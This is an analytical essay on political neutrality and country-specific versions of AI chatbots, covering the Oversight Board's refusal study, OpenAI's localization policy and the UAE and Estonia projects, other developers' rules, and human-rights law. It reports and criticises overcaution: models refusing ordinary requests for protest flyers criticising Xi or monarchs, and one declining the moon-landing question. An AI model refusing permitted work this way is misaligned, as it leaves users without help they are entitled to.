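In August 2026 the press presented this research as a story about China. Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026) said that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "unwittingly" respond like China's censored chatbots, and that researchers think the companies have done little to fix it. Osmonbekov covered the Nature paper and the Board's study together, but noted that neither shows Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies. Meta declined to comment to her, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

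The headline fits the Nature paper better than the Board's study. In the Board's study, Gemini 3 Pro refused three of five flyers about Xi, four of five about the Thai king and all five about the king of Cambodia. Chinese censorship is unlikely to explain the refusals about Cambodia's king.

The companies' silence matters because only they know whether they trained their models to behave this way. They may have chosen this behavior, or they may not have noticed the pattern.

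American products can also inherit Chinese restrictions more directly. Staunstrup (2026) reported in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* that American companies increasingly build on cheap, open Chinese models, and that the new models can keep some of the originals' silence about sensitive subjects. This is most likely when the original developer trained its restrictions into the model, as China's standard encourages, instead of relying on a filter on its own servers.

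### Law, danger or missing text?

The Board says it can't determine why the models refused. They may be treating foreign laws described in their training text as rules for themselves, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the king. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentioned such laws in almost all of its refusals about the Thai and Cambodian monarchs. Developers may have encouraged this, since all six companies tell users not to break local laws. But Turkey's results are hard to explain this way.

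Caution about users' safety fits more of the evidence. A protest flyer can get someone arrested, while a private opinion usually can't. The gap appeared when models were asked for critical material, but not when they were asked for opinions. Most models also refused flyers more often than poems. In the test with swapped city names, nearly all of the American models' refusals were of requests for help organising other people, for example in a petition campaign. The published figures imply that these models refused about 45% of requests to organise in China and about 1% of requests to express an opinion there.

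The American models were also far more reluctant to help organise against a government than in support of one. When requests went from expressing a view to organising, refusals rose by about 22 percentage points if the activity opposed the government and by 7 if it supported it. We would expect this if the refusals were meant to protect users, because people who rally in support of Beijing face less danger. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to mobilise people even in support of the government, which looks more like the Chinese state's wariness of any crowd.

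A model can reasonably warn users that criticising a foreign government may be dangerous, but that danger is a poor reason to refuse everyone. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate against events in China or Saudi Arabia. They are not breaking any law, and refusing to help would not protect them, though it might protect the government they want to criticise. Exiles with relatives at home may face real risks, but their own assessment of those risks is likely to be better than the model's.

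A shortage of training text is a weaker explanation. English-language jokes about Trump are far easier to find than jokes about King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia, so a model may have less to imitate for the king. But models have no training text about an invented city, and the American models refused almost no requests about one. Nor is there a shortage of text about Xi. Skewed training text clearly matters when the question is in Chinese, but it explains less in English, where the training text evidently included plenty of criticism of restrictive governments.

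Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash probably learned from similar web text, yet one refused 30% of the requests about restrictive states and the other refused none, which suggests that the difference arose later in development. The Board also thinks that a model's more consistent habits come mainly from post-training. Either excessive caution about safety or deference to law would fit this explanation, since a developer could train for both without meaning to single out any country.

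### An experiment that would separate them

Harsh speech laws and danger to protesters nearly always occur together, so comparing real countries can't easily separate their effects on a model's answers. Researchers could instead describe an invented country in the prompt and ask for the same protest flyer each time, changing only the law, the danger and where the user lives. A model that defers to the law should then respond differently from one that protects the user.

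| What the prompt describes | Model that defers to law | Model that protects the user |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism, no danger, user lives there | Writes the flyer | Writes the flyer |
| Ban on criticism, police enforce it, user lives there | Refuses | Refuses |
| Ban on criticism, user and protest are safely abroad | Refuses | Writes the flyer |
| No ban, but gangs attack protesters, user lives there | Writes the flyer | Refuses |

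The amount of training text about the country would be zero in all four cases, so it couldn't explain any difference between them. Anyone with ordinary paid access to the models could run this test. Its main weakness is that a model may treat questions about an invented country as a game and answer less cautiously, so the researchers should repeat the prompts with real countries and state the user's location.

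Measuring the role of training text requires access to a model's weights. Llama 4 Maverick would be a good subject, because its weights are public and its gap was 30 percentage points. Researchers could take Meta's base version, from before it was trained as an assistant, and give it a short, politically neutral round of post-training, much as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. If the new assistant also refused to write a flyer criticising Xi but wrote one criticising Trump, the cause would probably be its original training text. If it wrote both flyers, Meta's own post-training would be the likelier cause.

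## What have developers promised about country versions?

A slanted answer or a refusal is easier to judge if the developer has published the rule its model was meant to follow. OpenAI has probably published the most detailed rules on localization, meaning changes to a model's language, tone, content or values for one country. They appear in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, a short policy from 6 February 2026 that builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI writes that few countries can build a leading model themselves, and that governments want to adapt an existing one to local conditions, not just translate it.

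### Language, tone and facts

The central clause lets localization affect an answer's language or tone, but "it cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". The part about substance clearly bars ChatGPT from telling users in India that India controls Aksai Chin while telling users in China that China does.

A localized ChatGPT could state only true facts about Ayodhya and still slant its answers, by telling Hindi speakers only about the remains under the mosque and Urdu speakers only about the illegal demolition. The word "balance" should forbid this, because the October 2025 version of the Model Spec counts selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as ways of steering a user (OpenAI, 2025).

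Tone is harder to separate from substance. A model that writes of the Babri Masjid's "martyrdom" for Urdu readers and of a "structure" for Hindi readers favours a side each time, even though the switch looks like a change of tone. Under the Spec, the model should avoid subjective terms on controversial subjects unless it is quoting or citing someone. That rule would exclude "martyrdom" but might still allow "structure".

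OpenAI also needs a way to measure balance. Under its objectivity rule, the model should describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, which is close to due weight. But acceptance varies by country, as with the claims to Aksai Chin. If the model measured acceptance separately in each host country, the balance would change from country to country and the clause would mean very little. OpenAI presumably intends a single worldwide measure, but it should say so.

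The clause restricts what OpenAI does on purpose but can't remove differences that a model has already learned, such as ChatGPT's softer answers about China in Chinese. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, because training can lag behind a revision or teach unintended habits.

### When the law requires a change

OpenAI makes an exception for local law. If a law makes ChatGPT leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it adds for legal reasons. These notices must appear in every affected response. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI had promised only "further transparency" when it adapts a model in significant ways.

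Indian law allows maps of the country to show only the official border. If a user in Delhi asks ChatGPT for a map of India, it could draw that border and add that the law requires it, or decline to draw the map and give the same reason. Either way, the user would learn that maps elsewhere look different.

The February policy states flatly that localization will not override the Spec's binding rules, but the Spec exempts changes made for "legal compliance". Together, the two documents promise that the facts will stay the same unless the law requires a change, and that users will know when it does. This is weaker than the central clause suggests, but still far better than no promise.

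The value of OpenAI's promise depends on what the company counts as a legal requirement. In March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory that lawyers doubted was binding. The central clause would probably have forbidden OpenAI from changing ChatGPT's answers to satisfy it, but a cautious legal department might have treated the advisory as law anyway. Governments can also apply pressure in private, or ban the notice along with the content.

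Notifying users of an omission is also technically difficult, because something in the system has to detect it. An output filter that removes a paragraph can put a notice in its place, but a model that learned in post-training to avoid a subject may write a fluent answer that leaves it out without any notice.

### Which products the promises cover

Both clauses apply only to products OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. A few broader promises, which OpenAI calls red-line principles, apply wherever anyone uses its models.

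| Promise | Ordinary ChatGPT | A product that a government or company builds on OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| No use for severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
| No use for large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life | Binding | Binding |
| Privacy for users | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety information | Binding | Encouraged |
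| Same facts and balance in every country | Binding, except where the law requires a change | Encouraged |
| Notice of legal omissions and additions | Binding | Encouraged |

OpenAI says in the Spec that the consumer promises may not make sense for every customer, and that people who want a transparent version can always use OpenAI's own products. That is reasonable for most businesses. A debating club, for example, may want a chatbot that argues one side, and its members can get a balanced answer elsewhere. The argument is weaker for governments, because people can't easily switch to another government, and an official may have to use the chatbot the ministry supplies.

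It can also be unclear which promises apply to a national chatbot. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that offered to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens" (OpenAI, 2025). If OpenAI runs such a chatbot itself, its consumer promises should apply. If a ministry or local company offers the same model under its own name, OpenAI only encourages that customer to follow them, though citizens might notice no difference between the two products except the branding.

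Users of a government's version may not be able to find out what instructions it has. The Spec lets business customers keep their system prompts secret, but the model must refuse to discuss a secret prompt rather than lie about it. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks whether the model's instructions mention the word "delve", and the correct reply is that it can't help with that. An official who asked whether the chatbot had instructions to support the government's foreign policy could get the same reply, which would be honest but wouldn't answer the question.

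OpenAI's defence of its default settings has the same weakness. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI argues that only an explicit instruction should override objectivity, because this keeps any change of factual stance visible. The change is visible to users who give the instruction themselves, but if a government gives it in a hidden prompt, only the government can see the change.

The red lines still apply, but they are worded very generally. A government chatbot that gave opposition voters the wrong election date would clearly break the rule on civic participation. It is much less clear whether repeating an official claim to territory would break a red line. Iran has held three small islands in the Gulf, Abu Musa and the two Tunbs, since 1971, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) claims them. Ordinary ChatGPT should describe both claims. A version for the UAE government that called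 the islands Emirati land under occupation would be one-sided, but OpenAI could fairly argue that it was not manipulating anyone.

### The version for the UAE government

OpenAI may have to decide cases like this. On the day OpenAI published the localization policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI officials said the version was for the country's government. It was to speak the local Arabic dialect fluently and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

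That last claim comes from a single unnamed source and describes what the customer wanted. The companies were still working out the details, so it doesn't show that OpenAI promised the UAE a loyal chatbot. But OpenAI's policy wouldn't clearly have stopped the company from building one, since the promise about facts and balance covers only consumer products.

According to Albergotti, OpenAI adapts ChatGPT to a country through extra post-training because retraining the whole model would cost too much. OpenAI has specifically committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. That commitment would not cover a political line added in post-training, which needs no system message. In consumer products, only the broader clause in the February policy would cover it. Neither commitment covers a government's version.

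A ministry can reasonably want its own chatbot. Civil servants everywhere draft letters that state their government's position, and a British diplomat doesn't want a letter about the Falklands to call them the Malvinas. OpenAI also planned to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law prohibits content. The public loses little as long as the special version stays inside government offices.

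Even those notices could mislead users. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and a user who asks about gay rights gets a message that the request violates the law. A ban on promotion doesn't necessarily forbid questions, so the message could overstate the law and frighten the user. The February policy describes a better response, which is to answer and note whatever is missing.

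OpenAI also has financial reasons to please the UAE's government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the brother of the UAE's president and the country's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion in early 2026. This does not show that investors influenced ChatGPT's answers, but it is a good reason to want a binding rule in place of OpenAI's current encouragement.

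The project also fits poorly with the aims of OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI said the programme would spread "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, but the UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI admits that some of America's partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It promises to consider human rights and oversight as well as strategic interests, and it may narrow or end a partnership that goes wrong. Similar conditions would suit country versions, but these principles are for national security work.

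### What has happened in Abu Dhabi since

On 2 November 2026 Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who watched the signing of four agreements with OpenAI. Two of the agreements concern the state oil company and a sovereign investor. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the state news agency's account, doesn't mention a localized ChatGPT.

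In the government project, OpenAI's models help officials check applications for permits and certificates against regulations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that the system is already used for food imports. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. Essaid (2026) reports in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* that a senior official dated the partnership to early 2026, around the time of the G42 story. Abu Dhabi could usefully apply the same traceability to political answers, so that an official reading about the Gulf islands could see whether an instruction had shaped the wording.

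The remaining agreement matters more for contested narratives. OpenAI will work for five years with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring its models to government, businesses and education in the UAE. A chatbot that follows the government's line would be much harder to defend for teaching students what happened than for drafting a ministry's letters. The announcement doesn't say that schools will get such a chatbot. It also doesn't say whether OpenAI and G42 finished, changed or dropped the government version that Albergotti described.

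### Estonian schools

In its other known localization project, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. The February policy describes the pilot in one sentence and doesn't mention history lessons.

A curriculum determines which events students spend time on, so adapting a chatbot to one involves more than language and tone. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while the Russian government says Estonia joined lawfully. The evidence strongly favours the Estonian account, so a localized chatbot and the global one should give much the same answer, including to the many students who speak Russian at home. It is harder to decide how much emphasis each event should get. Suppose a curriculum gave five lessons to the Soviet deportations and one to Estonians who took part in the Holocaust.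 A chatbot that followed it closely could get every fact right and still change how much attention each subject receives.

The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities. In the Spec, OpenAI only encourages administrators of organisational subscriptions to follow its promises to consumers, so the binding rule about balance may not cover the Estonian version. OpenAI could easily settle this by extending the rule to schools. It could also list the curriculum documents it used, which are unlikely to be secret.

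OpenAI said in February that it was exploring pilots with other countries. Its partnership with Chile, announced on 17 November 2026, looks more like ordinary software adoption. OpenAI lists the partnership's aims as helping public offices use AI, training civil servants and supporting start-ups.

### Rules at the other developers

Other developers have published less about country versions and more about political balance in general. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It should also avoid false balance when the evidence is clear. Business customers can change some of these defaults, for example to have Claude argue one side for debate practice.

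Anthropic's constitution has no clause like OpenAI's on localization. It does have a rule that Claude should tell users what it can't help with, whatever a business customer's instructions, even if it can't say why. This rule applies more widely than OpenAI's notice, which includes a reason but is binding only in consumer products. A ministry's chatbot built on Claude should therefore at least tell users that it is declining a question about the Gulf islands. The rule wouldn't help a user who received a slanted answer instead of a refusal. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialized government model could have different rules.

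In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness, made up of 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposite political sides. A model loses marks if, for example, it writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few cursory lines for the other. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, so Anthropic evidently didn't design the test just to win it. However, one of Anthropic's own models did the main grading. The requests also concern American politics, so a Claude model could score well and still treat India's and Pakistan's claims unequally.

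Google has published a similar approach for its Gemini app. Unless the user asks for a particular view, Gemini should present several perspectives on politically contested subjects and not promote one of its own. Google leaves itself more room to have Gemini decline to answer, as it did when it restricted election questions in India. It also sells Gemini for data centres that a government can disconnect from the internet, and the rules for the consumer app are a poor guide to how Gemini will behave there.

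Meta made its main promise when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, saying that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to explain both sides of a contentious issue. It reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%. But when the Oversight Board tested Llama 4 Maverick, it found a large gap between countries, which a low average may not show.

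xAI's published system prompts for Grok have told the model to look for sources from all parties to a dispute and to assume that opinions in the media are biased. The second instruction is itself a political judgement, and it could lead Grok to discount careful reporting along with propaganda. Publishing the prompt at least lets people argue about it.

Mistral, a French company, has emphasized regional products and customers' control more than a single rule about balance. In February 2025 it released Saba, a separate model trained on text from the Middle East and South Asia, which it promoted as better at Arabic and several Indian languages and more sensitive to local culture. Knowing a region better may well improve the model's answers, but it doesn't settle how the model should answer when people there disagree.

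Humain, a company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, has promised nearly the opposite of what OpenAI promised. That August it launched an Arabic chatbot built on a Saudi model called ALLaM and advertised it as reflecting Islamic and Middle Eastern values. Many Saudis will prefer that to an American chatbot that treats their religion as a foreign custom. But Saudi Arabia has a Shia minority, and Sunni and Shia Muslims disagree about who should have led the community after Muhammad, so "Islamic values" don't determine how a chatbot should answer that question. In November 2025 Humain and xAI also announced plans to offer Grok across Saudi Arabia, so the country may end up with two chatbots that follow quite different rules.

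### Can outsiders check?

Anyone can test OpenAI's promise for ordinary ChatGPT by asking the same question many times, in the same language, from several countries. If the facts consistently differ and there is no legal notice, the promise has been broken. OpenAI has also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each. These can help identify a rule that a model doesn't follow anywhere, but there are too few per rule to find one that it fails to follow only in the UAE.

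| Developer | What outsiders can check | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whether ChatGPT's facts and legal notices match the policy in each country | A government's private version and its instructions |
| Anthropic | Claude's even-handedness, since the test is public and anyone can rewrite it for another country | Specialized models that the constitution doesn't cover |
| Google | The Gemini app's answers | Gemini on a government's disconnected servers |
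| Meta | Llama 4, by running the downloadable model | The training behind its newer, closed models |
| xAI | The published prompts and Grok's public replies | Whether a published prompt is the one in use, and what business customers add |
| Mistral | Its downloadable models | Versions that customers have retrained privately |
| Humain | The public chatbot and a small downloadable version of ALLaM | How the company decided which values to train into it |

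Testing a private government version would require a cooperative official or a leak. OpenAI could reduce this problem by requiring, as a condition of sale, that any government that wants its own political line in a chatbot show its citizens the instructions. Some governments would refuse and buy a model from another company or retrain a free one, but their citizens would at least know that OpenAI hadn't agreed to keep the instructions secret.

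## Who has standing to define neutrality for a country?

OpenAI has promised consumers the same balance of facts in every country, so somebody has to decide what a balanced answer about Kashmir or Jedwabne contains. Governments, courts, minorities and neighbouring states all claim a say, and they often confuse the authority to make rules with the authority to settle facts. A parliament or court can make a rule that people must follow even if they think it mistaken, but it cannot make a statement about the past true, because that depends on evidence.

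India's Supreme Court had the authority to decide who owned the site at Ayodhya, and its order binds people who disagree with it. A chatbot can therefore treat the judges' decision as final on ownership. Their finding about the twelfth-century building is different, because a ruling cannot change the archaeology. It is a careful assessment of the evidence, which a later excavation could overturn.

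### Governments and courts

The best argument for letting the host country's government define neutrality is that people should live under principles they have accepted themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, considers aligning AI with the principles of justice that a society already endorses, which would largely avoid imposing foreign values on it. An elected government can also argue that, of all those who claim to define neutrality, it is the only one the whole country has voted on.

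But Gabriel denies that "whoever happens to govern a territory" gets to decide how people there use AI. People who voted for a party because of its tax policy haven't thereby endorsed its claims about archaeology. If the government's view counted as neutral, the neutral account of Ayodhya could change after an election, and a minority could lose every vote about its own past. An unelected government has an even weaker claim, because although it may keep order, it can't show that people accept its version of history while it punishes them for questioning it.

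Courts have a better claim on questions of fact. They hear both sides, publish their reasons and, if independent, can rule against the government. But a court has to decide the case even when the evidence is weak, and it answers only the questions the parties bring. In a civil case, a finding that something is slightly more likely than not has the same legal effect as a near certainty, so a chatbot that reports "the court found a temple" leaves out how sure the court was.

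### Minorities and neighbours

Minorities often know what the majority's account leaves out, and they suffer most when it is wrong. But it is hard to decide who speaks for them, as Owaisi and Ansari's disagreement about the Babri Masjid shows. If every group in civil society could veto an answer, models could say very little. Historians and archaeologists have standing because of the evidence they can produce rather than the group they belong to.

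A neighbouring state's best argument for having a say in what counts as neutral is that a border has two sides, and neither should judge its own case. The obvious objection is that governments use their neighbours' history against them, and sometimes gain from keeping a dispute open. Pakistan's standing is much stronger on Kashmir, which it partly administers, than on a mosque in Uttar Pradesh. Even on Kashmir, Pakistan is entitled to have its claim reported accurately, but not to choose the wording of a model's whole answer.

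### Article 19 and General Comment 34

International bodies can claim to be outside these disputes. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on free speech, protects the right to hold opinions, with no exceptions. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict this second freedom, but only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

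The right to receive information belongs to the person who asks the chatbot. So even if a foreign developer has no free speech rights in India, as the Karnataka High Court held, an Indian user still has a right under the Covenant to read the answer.

*General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interprets Article 19, on freedom of expression. In paragraph 49, the Committee concludes that laws penalising "opinions about historical facts" are incompatible with the Covenant. States may not impose a general ban on erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. They may still restrict speech on the grounds listed in Article 19, but they must show a "direct and immediate connection" between the expression and a threat. Article 20 also requires them to ban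 incitement to hatred.

The Committee has not reviewed most of the laws in this table against the Comment, so the last column is a judgement about how they would probably fare.

| Law | Relevant test in the Comment | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| China's law on heroes and martyrs | No penalties for opinions about historical facts | Fails |
| India's offence of publishing a wrong map | A direct connection to a specific threat | Fails, since the prosecutor needn't show any harm |
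| India's offence of insulting a religion | No blasphemy laws except against incitement, and no favoured religion | Doubtful: it protects all religions equally but doesn't require incitement |
| EU minimum rule on genocide denial | Only restrictions that Articles 19 and 20 allow | Probably passes, since the speech must be likely to incite violence or hatred |
| France's ban on denying crimes tried at Nuremberg | The same | Unclear, since the prosecutor needn't show likely incitement |

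*Faurisson v France* is awkward for the Committee. It cites the 1996 case in a footnote to paragraph 49, but there it accepted a Holocaust denier's conviction under the French law, on the ground that his statements could strengthen antisemitism.

The treaty binds more than 165 countries, but nothing in it obliges them to accept the Committee's reading. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *General Comment No. 34* (2011) therefore goes too far in calling the Comment an authoritative interpretation that binds them. The better argument for giving the Comment weight is that the Committee spent two years on the text and heard from governments. Coliver, in *Article 19*, expects it to matter most in Asia and the Middle East, which have no regional human rights court to interpret such rights.

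Many states interpret their duties under the Covenant differently. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. When India joined, it declared that it would apply the limits on free expression in line with its own constitution. European governments have kept their memory laws. The European Court of Human Rights allows them some discretion, known as a "margin of appreciation", but the Committee expressly rejects this approach in paragraph 36. A European government that cites paragraph 49 against China is likely to face criticism of its own memory laws.

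The Comment limits what states may punish, but it doesn't define neutrality either. The Committee protects opinions it calls "erroneous", so it accepts that some accounts of the past are wrong. A chatbot has no duty to present those accounts as credible, even though people have a right to hold them.

### The American definition

The developer's home government can also define neutrality, as the United States has done. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that sets two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. In December, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added detailed instructions.

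The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This second principle is close to a test of what Patten calls neutral justification, because it depends on the developer's intent. A slant that a model picked up from its training text would not break it, but might break the first principle.

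Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add these principles to their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, told its purchasing staff to include both principles in new orders. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report biased answers, and an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

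The US government has a good defence of its executive order on "woke" AI, which is that customers may decide what to buy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market. China's standard, by contrast, applies to chatbots for the general public. The order's truth-seeking principle is also sensible, and would suit a question about what lay under the Babri Masjid.

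The order's opening section calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI and an example of what the rules should keep out. A definition of neutrality that begins by condemning one side's ideas does not treat both sides neutrally. Brookings asked what freedom from such "dogmas" would mean in practice.

The order gives the United States no standing to define neutrality elsewhere, though Trump said at the time that other countries didn't want "woke" AI either. India's constitution lets the state reserve government jobs and university places for disadvantaged castes. A model that treated every such policy as a destructive ideology would take a side in Indian politics.

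The guidance could still affect users abroad, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone. Agencies may also ask vendors about changes they made to comply with foreign regulations, so a developer that altered its maps for India might have to tell US agencies. The guidance doesn't require the developer to tell Indian users, though they have more use for the information.

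### The developer's claim

A developer has no territory to defend, and somebody has to choose the default answer. Its strongest argument for making that choice is that users who dislike it can go elsewhere. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) explains why this matters by distinguishing authority, which gives other people a reason to obey, from coercion, which restricts what people can do. In the paper's example, an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat gives its user no orders, and it coerces the user only if buying meat without it is difficult.

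By this reasoning, a developer's idea of neutrality is much less troubling in a country with ten competing chatbots than in one where every school must use the same product. Steingrüber and Baum suggest making sure people can always choose among AIs with different values.

Letting users choose between assistants works less well for facts than for shopping, because a user knows when an assistant has refused to buy meat but can't easily see what a chatbot has left out of an answer. People may also prefer the chatbot that agrees with them. The developer has no territorial claim of its own, but it has other interests, including government contracts and access to markets, that make it less detached than it seems.

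### Can a fair procedure replace a claimant?

If no claimant deserves the final word, perhaps a fair procedure could set the rules. Gabriel argues that AI developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. He describes three ways to find such principles.

The first is an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people endorse for different reasons. Human rights are his main candidate. They would rule out a chatbot that incites violence against Kashmiris, but they don't settle where a map should put the border.

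The second is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone who might turn out to be Indian, Pakistani, Chinese or Kashmiri would be unwise to choose the rule "follow the Indian government's map". They would more likely want a chatbot to say who controls each area and who claims it. This is a useful test of a rule, but a person who regards the land as sacred may see no reason to set that belief aside.

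The third is voting and public discussion, which Gabriel thinks could give the rules legitimacy. He asks whether the voters should be individuals or states. In a vote on Kashmir, the answer would change how much say each group has. If states vote, India, Pakistan and China have one vote each and Kashmiris have none. If individuals vote, India and China have about 1.4 billion people each, Pakistan has about 250 million, and roughly 20 million live in the disputed region.

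Voting is also a poor way to find out what happened. Its defenders sometimes cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a choice between a right and a wrong answer. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is 60% likely to be right, but only about 2% of the time if each is 40% likely to be right. People who learned history from the same textbook don't judge independently, so polling more of them adds little. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, supporters of expert rule could use the same theorem to argue that only experts should vote.

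### Three kinds of pluralism

Another approach is to build disagreement into the model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this. An "Overton" model presents every reasonable answer to a question. A "steerable" model adopts a particular perspective on request. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

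The distributional model suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. It would be a poor source of information about Kashmir, since it would give India's position to one user and Pakistan's to the next, and neither user would see the other position. A steerable model could draft India's case for a student debate, but it still needs a default for users who don't ask for a side.

That leaves the Overton model, which resembles the "reasonable pluralism" that Fisher and colleagues proposed. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training even a small model to present several defensible views. Deciding which views are reasonable is harder. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, *or* if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The claim that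 Babur destroyed a temple to build the mosque could qualify through popularity alone. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest that the model could state how much support or certainty each view has.

### The Collective Constitutional AI experiment

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether members of the public could write a model's rules. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who could propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

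The researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller group support a statement. With groups of roughly the sizes in the experiment, about 65% of all participants would agree, enough to win an ordinary vote. But the statement would score only 0.095, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. To reach that cut-off, a statement with 90% support in one group needed a little over 80% in the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) rightly warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule, but this score gives a large minority a good deal of protection.

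Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their rules, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two sets of rules overlapped, but the public's emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

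This experiment is good evidence that public input can produce a usable model, but weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked, because the researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed each rule. The participants asked for answers "as unbiased and objective as possible" without defining neutrality, and India, Pakistan and China would each describe their own maps that way. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that general principles rarely determine what to do in a particular case, so somebody has to interpret them. In this experiment the model interpreted them, and Huang and colleagues also left it to settle conflicts between rules.

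OpenAI later tried an international version, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed with a model's reading of OpenAI's own rules about 80% of the time, with gaps on some subjects, including political content. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English, which excludes most people in India and Pakistan. OpenAI decided which proposals to adopt, and it concedes that such a heavily automated process may not offer enough legitimacy.

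AI representatives might let far more people take part in decisions about AI. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an AI agent to argue for them, or gave their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, but using an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

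In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, however, agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. A ministry that knew this could tell its supporters to do the same. It is also easier to compromise on a budget than on a disputed past.

### Who counts as the public?

Each of these procedures needs a list of participants before it can begin. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that the legitimacy of any principles depends on first recognising who has the right to speak about them. Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar regress, in which a vote can justify its result only if something else has already justified the voting rules.

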